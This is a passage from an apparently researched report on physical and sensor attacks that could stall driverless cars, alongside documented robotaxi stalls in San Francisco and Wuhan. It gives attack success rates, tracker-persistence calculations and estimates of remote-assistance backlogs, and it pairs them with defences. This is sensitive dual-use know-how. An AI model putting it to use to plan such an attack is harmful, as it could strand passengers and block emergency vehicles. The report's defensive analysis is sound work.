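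However, the room was dim, and Bhupathiraju and colleagues expect that the attack would need more powerful lasers in daylight. They also tested only an incandescent traffic light. Modern lights use arrays of LEDs, which do not have the same reflectors. Incandescent lights were still widespread when they wrote the paper, but the attack has fewer targets in cities that replace them.

The real green lamp stays lit while the red one glows, so Bhupathiraju and colleagues suggest that software could treat two lit lamps as a sign of an attack. The rule would have to allow for normal combinations, such as the red and amber that some countries show together before green. It would also have to specify what the car does next, since stopping for a suspicious light is what the attacker wants.

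In *I Can See the Light*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) produced a false red light that people cannot see. They put infrared LEDs inside a small model of a traffic light and placed it in front of a Tesla Model 3. People saw an unlit model, but the camera recorded a colour close to red. The Tesla's display showed a red traffic light and, at the highest brightness, a line where the car should stop. The attack worked from up to about 10 metres away.

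Wang and colleagues tested a driver-assistance system, and the result is now five years old. They demonstrated a false red detection, but did not make a real, working green light register as red, and they did not test red to green. A driverless car that searches only the mapped regions might ignore a model traffic light placed somewhere else. LEDs fixed inside a real traffic light would be in the right region and could stay on through a whole green phase, but the green lamp would be lit at the same time, and the experiment did not test that case.

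An infrared filter on the camera would block the false light. Wang and colleagues estimated that the filter would add 10–15% to the cost of each camera, and warned that it could reduce the car's ability to see at night. They proposed, as an alternative, software that detects whether a light reflects off nearby surfaces, because in their tests the camera picked up reflections of visible light but not of infrared.

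Infrared attacks have since become more adaptable, though the more recent work targets traffic signs. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) misled sign classifiers at up to 20 metres with an infrared display whose content they could change remotely. They tested 12 models, so the vulnerability is not limited to one piece of software.

### Printed patterns below the light

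Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025), in *Fool the Stoplight*, attacked traffic-light detectors with printed patches. They designed each patch with full knowledge of the detector and placed it below the light, like a poster on its pole. Their threat model includes changing the detected colour from red to green and from green to red, but they physically tested only red to green, so they give no physical success rate for green to red.

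The patches often worked on single detectors and stored images, but were less effective on a research car driving itself around a test area in Karlsruhe. The car used ATLAS, a traffic-light system unrelated to the LiDAR benchmark of the same name, which combines detections from several cameras with the map and earlier images. In bright, clear weather, the patch lowered the system's confidence but did not change the detected colour from red to green. Under cloud, the detected colour sometimes changed. As the car came closer, the result began to switch between red and green, and below 2 metres the system always recovered the correct colour.

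Some patches also made the traffic light disappear from the detector's output, and ATLAS then reported its state as "unknown". This side effect is more relevant to a stalling attack than the colour change. Pavlitska and colleagues consider it a less realistic threat because a stored map can reveal that a light is missing. The map is a good defence against running a red light, but it can also cause a stall. In Tang's simulation, Apollo stopped at the green light because the map showed a light that the detector could not find.

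A patch needs no power and stays in place, so one that reliably hid a green light could hold a car through a whole green phase, but the tests did not establish this. The attack also became weaker at short distances, so it is unclear whether the patch would work on a car at the stop line. This weakening might protect cars more at junctions where the signal stands beside the stop line than at those where it hangs on the far side.

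General defences have begun to include such patterns. *AdROD* (2026), a method for making object detectors more robust, covers patterns near a traffic light as well as those attached to signs, people and vehicles. It counts an attack as successful if the detector misses an object, misclassifies it or puts it in the wrong place, which includes both false reds and missed lights.

### Recognising green too late

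A car can also wait at a green light because its software is still processing an image of the red one. *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that slow perception by targeting Pix2Seq, a detector that lists objects one after another until it produces an end symbol. The attack changes the image slightly to make that symbol less likely to appear, so the detector runs longer.

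In simulation, the attack increased the average processing time from about 0.1 seconds to 3.2 seconds. It required full knowledge of the detector. The researchers suggest that an attacker could put the pattern on a roadside object or on a sticker on the camera. A detector that produces all its results in one step has no end symbol to suppress, but other attacks may still slow it down.

The delay at a traffic light can be longer than the 3.2 seconds the software takes to process an image. If the software starts on an image just before the light turns green, it reports red 3.2 seconds later. If it only then takes the next image, it needs another 3.2 seconds to report green, and the car would start about 6.4 seconds late. If it starts on an image just after the light turns green, the car would start about 3.2 seconds late. The light in the simulation stayed green for 20 seconds, so the delay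 would use up 16–32% of the green phase.

Chen and colleagues describe this late start as a possible effect, but their traffic-light result is the opposite error, in which the car ran a red light. They do not report success rates for the two kinds of error. The attack would not by itself cause a stall, because the car would eventually recognise the green light. But the car could still fail to get through before the light changed if it was some way back in a queue or the green phase was very short.

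The table below separates results that could make a car stop from those that could make it run a red light. The last column is a judgement based on the mechanism and the longest effect researchers demonstrated.

| Attack | At a green light | At a red light | Could it last for a whole green phase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False GPS position | 100% stopped with a 5 m offset, in simulation | 100% drove through with a 3 m offset, in simulation | Yes, if the car relies on GPS alone |
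| Laser aimed at the camera | Green to red: 86.25% with the most vulnerable camera, 18% from the roadside | Red to green: 30% with the most vulnerable camera, 42.1% from the roadside | Not shown; the longest success was just over 1 second |
| Laser aimed at the lamp | Green to red: 100% of frames in the moving test | Red to green: 86% of frames in the moving test | Plausible with incandescent lamps in dim conditions |
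| Infrared LEDs | False red on a model light; no test with a lit green lamp | Not tested | Plausible, if red prevails over the real green |
| Printed patch | No physical green-to-red test | Red to green worked inconsistently on a research car | Possible if the patch hides the light |
| Slowed perception | Late start described but not demonstrated | Ran a red light in simulation | No, the delay is a few seconds |

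### Checks on the state of the signal

The most direct protection against a false GPS position is to check it against other measurements. The software can match LiDAR scans of the surroundings to the map, and motion sensors can show that a stationary car has not moved 5 metres to the side. The software could also search a larger part of the image when the region of interest contains no traffic light. It would then have to decide which light applies to the car, which the region was meant to settle, so a green light found this way may not be enough to justify driving on.

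Many junctions have more than one light for the same lane, which gives the car another way to check. When Pavlitska and colleagues put a patch under only one of several relevant lights, the attack failed because the result for the unaffected light prevailed. Those tests tried to make a red light read as green, so they do not show whether ATLAS would follow an unaffected green light over a false red one. A cautious system might stop for any red light it detects, in which case extra lights would give an attacker trying to stall the car more targets. Extra lights would also offer little help against a false position, which moves the regions for all the lights at once.

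A car could detect a false red light if it lasts longer than the signal's usual red phase. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, the signal was red for 15 seconds at a time, so a car that still detected red after 30 seconds would have reason to doubt its camera. This check works best when the signal follows a fixed schedule. Many real signals adjust to traffic or give priority to buses and emergency vehicles, so a long red light may be genuine.

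Some junctions also broadcast the state of their signals by radio. A message that the light is green would contradict a false red in the camera image, and neither a laser nor a patch would affect the message. But the car must match the message to its own lane, so a false position could cause errors here too. Relying on radio alone is also risky. In *Human Driver Temperament* (2026), a simulation study, cars that lost the messages when an attacker flooded the channel either ran red lights or stopped before the junction, depending on their fallback rule.

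Finally, the car can watch the other traffic. If the vehicles beside it set off and the cross traffic stops, the light has probably changed. This would be hard for an attacker to fake, and the car's sensors already track those vehicles. But the neighbouring lane may have its own signal, some drivers run red lights, and an empty junction has no traffic to watch. For delayed perception, Chen and colleagues similarly suggest using predictions about the wider traffic, because they stay valid for longer than a single camera image.

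The timing or the traffic may justify asking remote assistance for help, but neither is a safe reason to drive through what looks like a red light. How much the staff can do depends on the attack. If the GPS position is false, the software crops out the green light, but the full camera image still shows it, so a person who sees that image could recognise the error quickly. With a laser stripe or a glowing red lens, the false colour is part of the image, and the staff would have to notice the stripe, the second lit lamp or the traffic moving past.

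## How long a false stop lasts

A false obstacle normally has to appear in more than one LiDAR scan or camera image to stall a car. The false input has to be accepted by the tracker, remain plausible when checked against the other sensors and last longer than any timeout in the planner. After that, the stop continues until the attack ends, remote staff get the car moving or someone drives it away.

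### How a tracker confirms and drops objects

In ordinary driving, detectors sometimes report a nonexistent object for a frame or two (a frame is one camera image or LiDAR scan) or briefly miss a real one. The tracker smooths out both kinds of error by linking detections from successive frames into a track for each object. Later modules work from these tracks.

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual way to track objects across camera frames. A Kalman filter estimates each object's position and velocity from noisy detections and predicts where the object will be in the next frame. The tracker matches new detections to these predictions, mainly by how much their bounding boxes overlap, and the filter uses the matches to correct its estimates.

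The tracker starts a track only after the detector has reported an object for a certain number of frames, and deletes the track after a larger number of frames with no matching detection. Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation of 0.2 seconds (six frames at 30 frames a second) for starting a track and two seconds (60 frames) for deleting it. They add that real systems usually use smaller numbers.

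With these settings, keeping a false object on the list is easier than removing a real one. To remove a real car, an attack has to hide it for 60 frames in a row, and a single detection restarts the count. A false obstacle has to be detected in six frames to get a track, and then one matching detection every two seconds is enough to keep the track.

Shen and colleagues cite an estimate by Jia and colleagues that hiding an object from a detector may not affect tracking, even with a 98% success rate. An attack that fails in one frame out of every 60 succeeds 98.3% of the time, but the real object keeps its track. But if frames were independent, an attack with a 98% success rate would hide the object for 60 frames in a row after about 118 frames on average, or four seconds. When the attack creates a false obstacle instead, the tracker's persistence helps the attacker.

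Jia and colleagues also exploited this persistence with an attack that shifts the detected box of a parked car slightly towards the road for a few frames, which gives the parked car's track a false sideways velocity. The track can then drift into the lane and stay there for up to two seconds after the detections return to normal. In digital tests on 20 video clips, the attack succeeded nearly every time when it controlled three frames in a row. Two seconds is enough to cause emergency braking, but an attacker would have to keep repeating the attack to stall the driverless car.

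### A false obstacle that appears in 75% of frames

Suppose that a false obstacle already has a track, that the attack succeeds in 75% of frames, and that the tracker drops the object after five misses in a row. If every frame is independent of the others, the average number of frames before the drop is

frames = (1 / qⁿ − 1) / (1 − q)

where q is the chance of a miss and n is the number of misses in a row. Here q is 0.25 and n is 5, so the result is

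(1,024 − 1) / 0.75 = 1,364 frames

At ten frames a second, that average is about 136 seconds. Durations vary widely, and the tracker has about a 35% chance of dropping the object within the first minute.

The result is very sensitive to both assumptions:

| Frames in which the attack succeeds | Average time to three misses in a row | Average time to five misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
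| 75% | 8.4 seconds | 136 seconds |
| 90% | 111 seconds | 3.1 hours |

If the tracker waited the recommended two seconds, or 20 consecutive misses at this frame rate, the formula would give about 4,600 years for an attack that succeeds in 75% of frames. No real attack would last that long. The formula assumes that frames are independent, but misses tend to come in runs with a common cause, such as an unsteady hand or a lorry passing between the attacker and the sensor. Successes also come in runs, because a waiting car's sensors record almost the same scene from one frame to the next.

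For example, an attack might work for three seconds, fail for one, and repeat. It succeeds in 75% of frames, but a tracker that allows five misses drops the object half a second into the first gap. A tracker that allows 20 misses never drops it. The longest gap therefore matters more than the average success rate, but published results usually give the average. Cao and colleagues reported a 75% success rate for their laser patterns, averaged over many scans. This could mean that some patterns nearly always work and others nearly always fail.

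Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) use a similar rule in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of 121 papers. They rate an attack's continuity as medium at best if it succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames, but they assume that tracking can turn intermittent errors into a continuous one.

Even if the tracker drops the false obstacle, the car may hardly move before the obstacle returns. If the tracker starts a new track after two successful frames in a row, an attack that succeeds in 75% of frames needs about three frames on average, or 0.3 seconds. A car pulling away at 1 metre per second squared would roll about 5 centimetres in that time.

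### Why a waiting car is easier to hold

A false obstacle has to appear fixed to the road. At 50 km/h, a car whose sensor records ten frames a second gets about 1.4 metres closer to a parked vehicle between frames, so the attacker has to bring the false obstacle closer by the same amount. If the false obstacle stays at a constant distance from the moving car's sensor, the tracker will register a vehicle driving ahead at the same speed, which the car can follow. Once the car has stopped, the distance should stay constant.

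The false object can also be less precise. If a false car 4.5 metres long jumps lengthways by 35 centimetres between scans, as the laser pattern made by Sato and colleagues did, its old and new boxes still share 86% of their combined area. The tracker should therefore have little trouble matching them. Zhang and colleagues note that printed patterns are harder to use on moving cars, because the camera's view keeps changing while the pattern stays the same.

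However, an attacker may need a false obstacle at close range to keep a car waiting, and a real object at that range would return many LiDAR points. Zhang and colleagues think false objects within five metres are still difficult to create against modern sensors and robust detectors.

The object's label may also have to stay the same. Apollo and Autoware make it harder to match a detection to a track of a different type. When Zhang and colleagues changed a real car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second in recorded data, the tracker they used discarded the car's track and began a new one. A false obstacle whose label kept changing could also lose its track, although the new track might still keep the driverless car stopped.

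### Agreement among sensors

Sensor fusion can remove a false obstacle that appears in only one sensor's data, unless the software lets a single sensor stop the car. If the camera and LiDAR must agree, the attacker has to make the same object appear in both, in the same place and at the same time.

If the attacker in the earlier example had to fool two sensors, and each attack succeeded independently in 75% of frames, both would succeed together in only 56% of frames. The average time before five misses in a row would fall from 136 seconds to about 11. It would fall less if the two attacks failed at the same moments, but the attacker would still need two working methods instead of one.

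Most fusion software weighs the sensors' evidence rather than requiring them to agree, so an attacker who controls one channel has to make its error outweigh the data from the others. According to Zhang and colleagues, Hallyburton and colleagues did this by changing only the LiDAR data, in an area chosen so that LiDAR would dominate the combined result. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data by one second, a detector that combined it with camera images missed a real vehicle 10 metres ahead.

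Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, only four were tested against sensor fusion. The other 55 may therefore succeed less often than reported on a car that combines data from its sensors.

Sensor fusion does little against a false red light, because LiDAR can't detect the color of a traffic light. It also does little against a real box at the roadside, since the sensors are correctly detecting an object that is there.

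### Timeouts and new routes

A timeout could end some false stops by letting the planner proceed after a fixed wait. Apollo has timeouts at junctions with stop signs, but two parked bicycles defeated them. A timeout makes sense there because the car is waiting for its turn, and another driver may have given way. It makes much less sense for a red light or a blocked lane, because a real wall would still be there after five minutes. The Autoware car that stopped for roadside boxes had no timeout that would release it.

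A new route is a safer way out, but the car needs room to take it. The car can often go round a false obstacle on a road with several lanes, but on a narrow street it may have to reverse or turn round, which is difficult with traffic behind it. A new route also won't help against an attacker who follows the car to block its lane changes.

Cars have become better at getting past obstacles without help. In a letter to US Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), the robotaxi company Motional reports that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote assistance in 2022 and now account for about 6%. It attributes the drop to better lane changes and other avoidance manoeuvres. These are shares of all remote interactions, so they don't show how much the number of requests for help with obstacles fell. But they suggest that a false obstacle in one lane of a wide road is less likely to stall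 a car than it was in 2022.

Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two attacks that could make avoidance harder. One would place false objects beside the road, where an overcautious planner might stop for them. The other would use several sensor attacks in sequence to keep a car at a junction permanently.

### How much of this whole-car tests have measured

Component-level tests give little information about how long a car stays stopped. In the survey by Shen and colleagues, 16 of 63 works (25.4%) included a system-level test. For attacks on camera object detection, the most studied target, the share was only 7.4%. All the drone attacks they used for comparison had system-level tests, as did 94% of attacks on speech recognition.

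Cost explains part of the gap. Shen and colleagues say a suitable car costs about $250,000, and researchers also need a test site and a way to keep people safe. To make such tests cheaper, Shen and colleagues built a simulation platform, which they used to test attacks on stop-sign detection under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The component-level and system-level results often contradicted each other.

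A test that links a detector, a tracker and a prediction model can still miss features of a real driving system. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo smooths an object's path before predicting its movement, and may not predict any if the object is too slow. An attack that depends on the system predicting that a parked car will move could therefore work on a researcher's simplified system and fail on Apollo.

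More recent experiments include more of the driving system, but they don't show how long a commercial robotaxi would stay stopped. Sato and colleagues attacked a vehicle controlled by Autoware in 2025, and Pavlitska and colleagues used a self-driving research car, but neither team set out to measure a stall. *Beyond Crash* (2026) tested an attack called JackZebra in simulations where the car's actions changed what it saw next, and on a Donkey Car, a small self-driving model car with a camera. The attack was meant to hijack the car while it appeared to drive normally, so the results provide little evidence about stalling.

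### What remote staff can do

If the car's own software can't end the stop, the next step is remote assistance. In February 2026, Senator Markey asked seven American operators how their remote staff work. Their replies describe the following powers:

| Operator | What remote staff can do | Direct control of the car |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (lorries) | Give information and advice | None |
| May Mobility | Approve the car's proposals or suggest others | None |
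| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest a path or tell the car where to stop | None |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | None |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or destination, move the car a short way, restart its systems | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | None in normal use; a tool can move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph (3 km/h) |
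| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | None |

Waymo had never used its 2 mph tool outside training when it wrote to the senator.

According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the company's staff can see live views from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the recordings. They can tell the car that a lane is closed, ask it to use a particular lane or propose a path. If a laser made the car detect a vehicle that wasn't there, the 3D picture might show a vehicle where the cameras showed an empty lane, and a person could notice the difference.

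Staff who notice the error can't necessarily free the car, because the driving software can override their suggestions. Motional says that its car will not proceed if it detects an object in the planned path, whatever the staff suggest. This rule protects real people whom the staff have overlooked, but it would also keep the car stopped for a false obstacle. The staff could suggest a path around it if there were room. The letters do not describe any way for staff to delete a detected object.

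But the software doesn't always reject bad advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Remote advice can evidently get a car to proceed when it should wait, so it could probably also end some false stops.

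Waymo reports that the average time from a request to an answer is "a matter of seconds". Signal delay is a small part of that. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. That delay could be dangerous if someone were steering a moving car remotely, but it makes almost no difference when the car is stopped.

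A bigger problem is that the car usually has to request help. Waymo's staff do not watch cars continuously, and Zoox's staff monitor the fleet but step in only after a request. A car that stops for a strange obstacle may send a request quickly, but a car waiting at a false red light may not. A passenger might notice the problem first, and Tesla's passengers can request help themselves.

Remote help can also make a stall longer. In the video of a Waymo car stuck at traffic cones, the car called for it twice. Wan and colleagues report that this made the problem worse, and the stop ended only after a roadside team arrived.

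### When requests outnumber the staff

A single stalled car hardly affects a large remote team, but many simultaneous stops could overwhelm it. Suppose that four people each handle 20 requests an hour. Together they clear 80. If 180 requests arrive every hour, the backlog grows by

180 − (4 × 20) = 100 requests an hour

After one hour, a new request would wait about 75 minutes if the staff answered in order. The company would need nine people to keep up. If the attack then ended and requests fell to 40 an hour, the four people would still take two and a half hours to clear the 100 that were waiting.

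These figures assume three minutes per request. Waymo says its interactions typically last only seconds, so its staff could normally handle many more requests. But a false obstacle may take longer to resolve, because it is an unusual problem and a car that rejects the first suggestion may need another. If the average rose to six minutes, the same four people would clear only 40 requests an hour.

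In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. If each handled 20 requests an hour, together they would clear 1,400 an hour. Fewer may be available for a given request, because Waymo assigns each one to someone certified for that type of problem. A specialist team in the United States deals with collisions, police and towing. About half of Waymo's remote staff work in the United States. If every shift has the same split, this team can have no more than about 35 people on duty.

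Outsiders can't work out how close the companies are to their limits. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that all seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. The California figures that Hubbard reported for the third quarter of 2026 give a partial answer for Waymo. They average about 73 assisted stops an hour over day and night. That is far below 1,400, but the 70 staff also covered other states, and demand is higher at busy times.

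An attacker who stalled cars one at a time would therefore be unlikely to overwhelm Waymo's staff. The greater risk is an event that affects many cars at once, such as a power cut that turns off traffic lights across a district. An attack during such an event could stall a car for longer because the car's request for help would join the same queue as the others.

Zoox says that when its remote staff are too busy, it can bring in more people, move work to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. Fewer cars would mean fewer new requests for help, but the cars already stuck would still need it. For passengers, withdrawing cars also has much the same effect as mobility denial.

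### Sending someone to the car

When remote help fails, someone has to go to the car. Waymo's roadside assistance team retrieves cars manually, and Motional may send nearby field staff. Tesla says its remote control is meant to avoid the wait for someone to arrive.

Once a person is at the car, moving it can be quick. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who moved a Waymo car during an emergency. He got into the front seat after about 30 seconds. With Waymo's help, he then took nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving and drive the car into a nearby garage. Waymo says the whole episode lasted less than three minutes.

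That time does not include travel by a roadside team, because the officer was already there. The Waymo car stuck at the cones, which was delayed for more than ten minutes in total, gives a rough idea of a longer case. Neither Waymo's letter nor its 2024 description of remote assistance gives a typical arrival time, which would depend on traffic and distance. The queue behind a stalled car could also delay the team sent to move it.

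Manual driving ends the stall for that car, since the false input no longer controls the brakes. The attack may continue, because the laser or roadside box that stopped the car can also stop the next robotaxi. The person who retrieves the car may be able to remove the box, but only if they realise it caused the stop.

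## Stalled driverless cars on public streets

Robotaxis have stalled on public streets many times, usually by accident but occasionally because people stopped them on purpose. The companies, police forces and city agencies that have explained the main cases have not blamed any of them on forged LiDAR, radar or camera signals.

It remains unclear whether anyone has ever spoofed a commercial robotaxi's sensors on the road. Waymo's cars need help so often that a stop caused by a laser would look much like any other stop unless someone examined the sensor data. Outsiders can't do that, because Waymo claims confidentiality for its detailed reports on stops.

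### Cones on the bonnet

In July 2023, members of an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars in San Francisco. The cars flashed their side lights and did not move, according to an NPR report carried by the local broadcaster KQED. The protest came just before a state vote on whether the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise could expand across the city and charge for rides. A Mission Local (2023) reporter accompanied the group, which stopped one car from each company within 45 minutes.

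Putting a cone on the bonnet exploited the software's caution about anything unexpected close to the car. NPR's reporter said on LAist that the cone confuses the sensors, but it is not clear what the software detected. It may have registered the cone as an obstacle, or lost part of a sensor's view behind it. The cone was a real object that the car could not get away from by taking a new route, so someone had to come and lift it off.

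The protesters told Mission Local that company teams could arrive within about ten minutes. This is one of the few available figures for roadside response times, but it comes from the protesters and describes single cars on ordinary nights.

Waymo described the protest as vandalism and said it would report anyone it caught to the police, according to TechSpot (2023). Cruise told Fortune (2023) that the cones had little effect on its fleet, but warned that blocking cars could cause congestion. The group limited the harm by staying off bus routes, but an attacker who wanted to cause disruption would have no reason to avoid them.

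People can also stop a robotaxi by standing in its way. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes two men who stood in front of a Waymo and asked the passenger for her number while the car waited. The car was right to wait, so this was not a false stop, but it trapped the passenger just as a false stop would.

### Fifty cars on one dead-end street

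In July 2025, software engineer Riley Walz disrupted Waymo's service by gathering 50 people at dusk on what he called San Francisco's longest dead-end street and having them all order a Waymo at the same time (SFist, 2025). Nobody got in, and Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee, about $250 in total. Walz made the prank public in October.

He called it a DDOS, or distributed denial of service, an attack in which many computers overwhelm a website with requests. The prank exploited the ordering system, which apparently had no rule against sending 50 cars to the same dead end. The cars were responding to real orders at a real address, so the prank did not attack their perception or planning.

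*Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025) reports that the prank led to a shutdown of the service in the immediate area, and Fortune (2026) reports that Waymo disabled rides until the next morning. Other customers nearby therefore lost the service for a night, although the cars were working normally. Jamming a street by ordering robotaxis is far cheaper and easier than doing it by forging a sensor signal. It is also easier to trace, because every order comes from a customer's account.

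### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a junction with dark signals as an all-way stop, but sometimes a car sends remote assistance a request to confirm that it can cross, and waits for the answer.

Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was young, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

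Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's robotaxi services. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests rose far above their usual number. Replies slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for them. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off.

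The CPUC counts a stop as a "stoppage event" if it lasts at least two minutes and the car cannot proceed without outside help. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 such stops, almost two per car. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and the rest ended with people retrieving it.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports at least 63 retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

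The 1,593 stops are a poor measure of the harm. Waymo points out that they include ordinary waits in heavy traffic or behind another stationary vehicle, and that only an expert review could show whether a car needed the help it got. But a 40-minute stop also counts the same as a two-minute one.

Waymo's cars met thousands of traffic lights that showed no colour and crossed most of those junctions without a long delay. An attack that hides one green light from a Waymo, similar to the simulated GPS attack on Apollo, might therefore cause only a pause and a quick request for help, as long as the staff are not busy.

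But the comparison is loose, because the camera can still see the housing of a dark signal, whereas a false position can leave the software with no signal in view. The power cut also doesn't show how cars respond to a false red light.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a district as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and send fewer requests. Neither change would help much against an attack at a single junction, which would not set off the alert or justify marking a whole district.

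### How long help took to arrive

The city's records are better evidence of how the stalls affected other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), from the agency that runs the city's public transport, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The busiest period was from 6 to 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service.

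Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. In the end, the mayor contacted Waymo directly.

In the worst reported delay, an ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when a Waymo team would get there. Another Waymo blocked Grant Avenue while firefighters were heading to a burning building, and a dispatcher who had called Waymo at 5:43 was still on hold at 5:53. Waymos also blocked public transport vehicles in seven of the incidents, delaying one by 41 minutes.

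First responders moved the cars themselves in at least four cases, though Waymo knew of only two. SFMTA thinks its own figures are also too low, because its staff had more urgent things to do than fill in reports. It also says the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

The backlog of requests may not explain every case. Firefighters found a Waymo blocking traffic when they reached the burning substation at about 2:20 pm, before the rise in requests at 5 pm. They had to move the car to let other fire crews through.

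During the worst delays, the cars were waiting for remote staff while dispatchers were waiting for someone to answer the hotline. The wait on the hotline would also have delayed anyone trying to report a car that an attacker had stalled.

Some of the stalled robotaxis also blocked each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the company's system treats every car as independent. A resident interviewed by Fortune (2025) saw five Waymos crowding the junction outside his home.

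Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, says in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) that when the first car in a line of robotaxis cannot determine how to proceed, the ones behind it stop too. An attacker might therefore need to target only the first car, because it would then be a real obstacle to the others.

### More than a hundred cars in Wuhan

The largest of these stalls in China happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. A traffic police officer said at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

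Police received the first reports at 8:57 pm, and police, transport officials and Apollo Go staff went out to the cars, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some cars had stopped on overpasses and elevated roads. Gioino (2026) reports that passengers there were trapped for up to two hours.

The term "system failure" is too vague to show what went wrong, but so many cars stopped at about the same time that the cause was probably something they shared, such as a central server or a software update. A laser or a roadside box affects only the cars that come near it, so repeating the Wuhan stall on purpose would probably require breaking into the company's computers.

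The Chinese authorities then stopped issuing new licences for driverless cars and halted new test projects, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension also applied to Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, whose cars had not caused the problem. This counts against damaging a rival as a motive for an attack, as some have suggested, because in China at least, a company that secretly stalled a competitor's fleet could have lost its own chance to expand.

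### Fifty minutes at a green light

The case most similar to the stalls in laboratory studies is also one of the least well documented. Wilson (2026), in *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'*, describes a video that a driver posted on 20 May 2026. In it, the driver says she has been stuck between two motionless Waymos for 50 minutes, while the light has turned green about ten times. She called 911, and the dispatcher told her someone had already reported the cars and an officer was on the way.

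She got out before any officer appeared in the video. One of the Waymos began to reverse, which opened a gap, and a woman from the car behind directed her through it. Wilson does not report when the Waymos left or who moved them.

The driver is the only source for these times, and they are somewhat inconsistent. Ten light changes in 50 minutes would mean one green every five minutes, which is slow for a traffic light. She may have overestimated the wait or missed some of the changes. Waymo had not commented when the article appeared, so the cause of the stall is unknown.

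A false red light or a false obstacle would probably keep cars stopped at a green light, but nothing in the account points to an attack. A software fault or an unanswered request for help could look the same from the car behind. A false red light also does not explain the reversing well, since it gives a car no reason to back up. Telling an attack from a fault would require the car's record of what it detected, which only Waymo has.

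### Flat batteries on the Fourth of July

On 4 July 2026, crowds came to San Francisco's Presidio district to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. KQED reports that more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours. According to a letter from Mayor Daniel Lurie, driverless cars were also stopped in traffic lanes by the end of the show, and the city's shuttle buses could not get through.

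In The New York Times' *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), the city's fire chief says that Waymo had a team ready to take manual control of stuck cars. Even so, reports of stalled Waymos came in more than two hours before the fireworks began. Several cars ran out of battery power, and tow trucks could not reach them through the traffic. The city's emergency management department wrote in a letter that clearing the cars took two hours.

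Waymo told NBC Palm Springs (2026) that extreme congestion had made some of its cars run out of power while idling. Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home* instead calls the Waymos a key reason for the congestion. Both can be true, because the cars that ran out of power in traffic then held up other vehicles, including the trucks that had come to remove them.

A stalled car keeps using power for its computers and sensors. If the stop lasts long enough, or the battery is nearly empty to begin with, the car may be unable to leave even after the false signal ends. The 4 July reports don't say how charged the flat batteries were when the cars stopped, so they don't show how long a stalled car takes to drain its battery. Draining a well-charged car would probably take hours, far longer than any laser attack has lasted in a published test.

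### Stops at flood water

On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco. A Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few lanes drivers could still use (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Another Waymo was out of action at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street, according to the incident database entry *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026). Several of the company's cars caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

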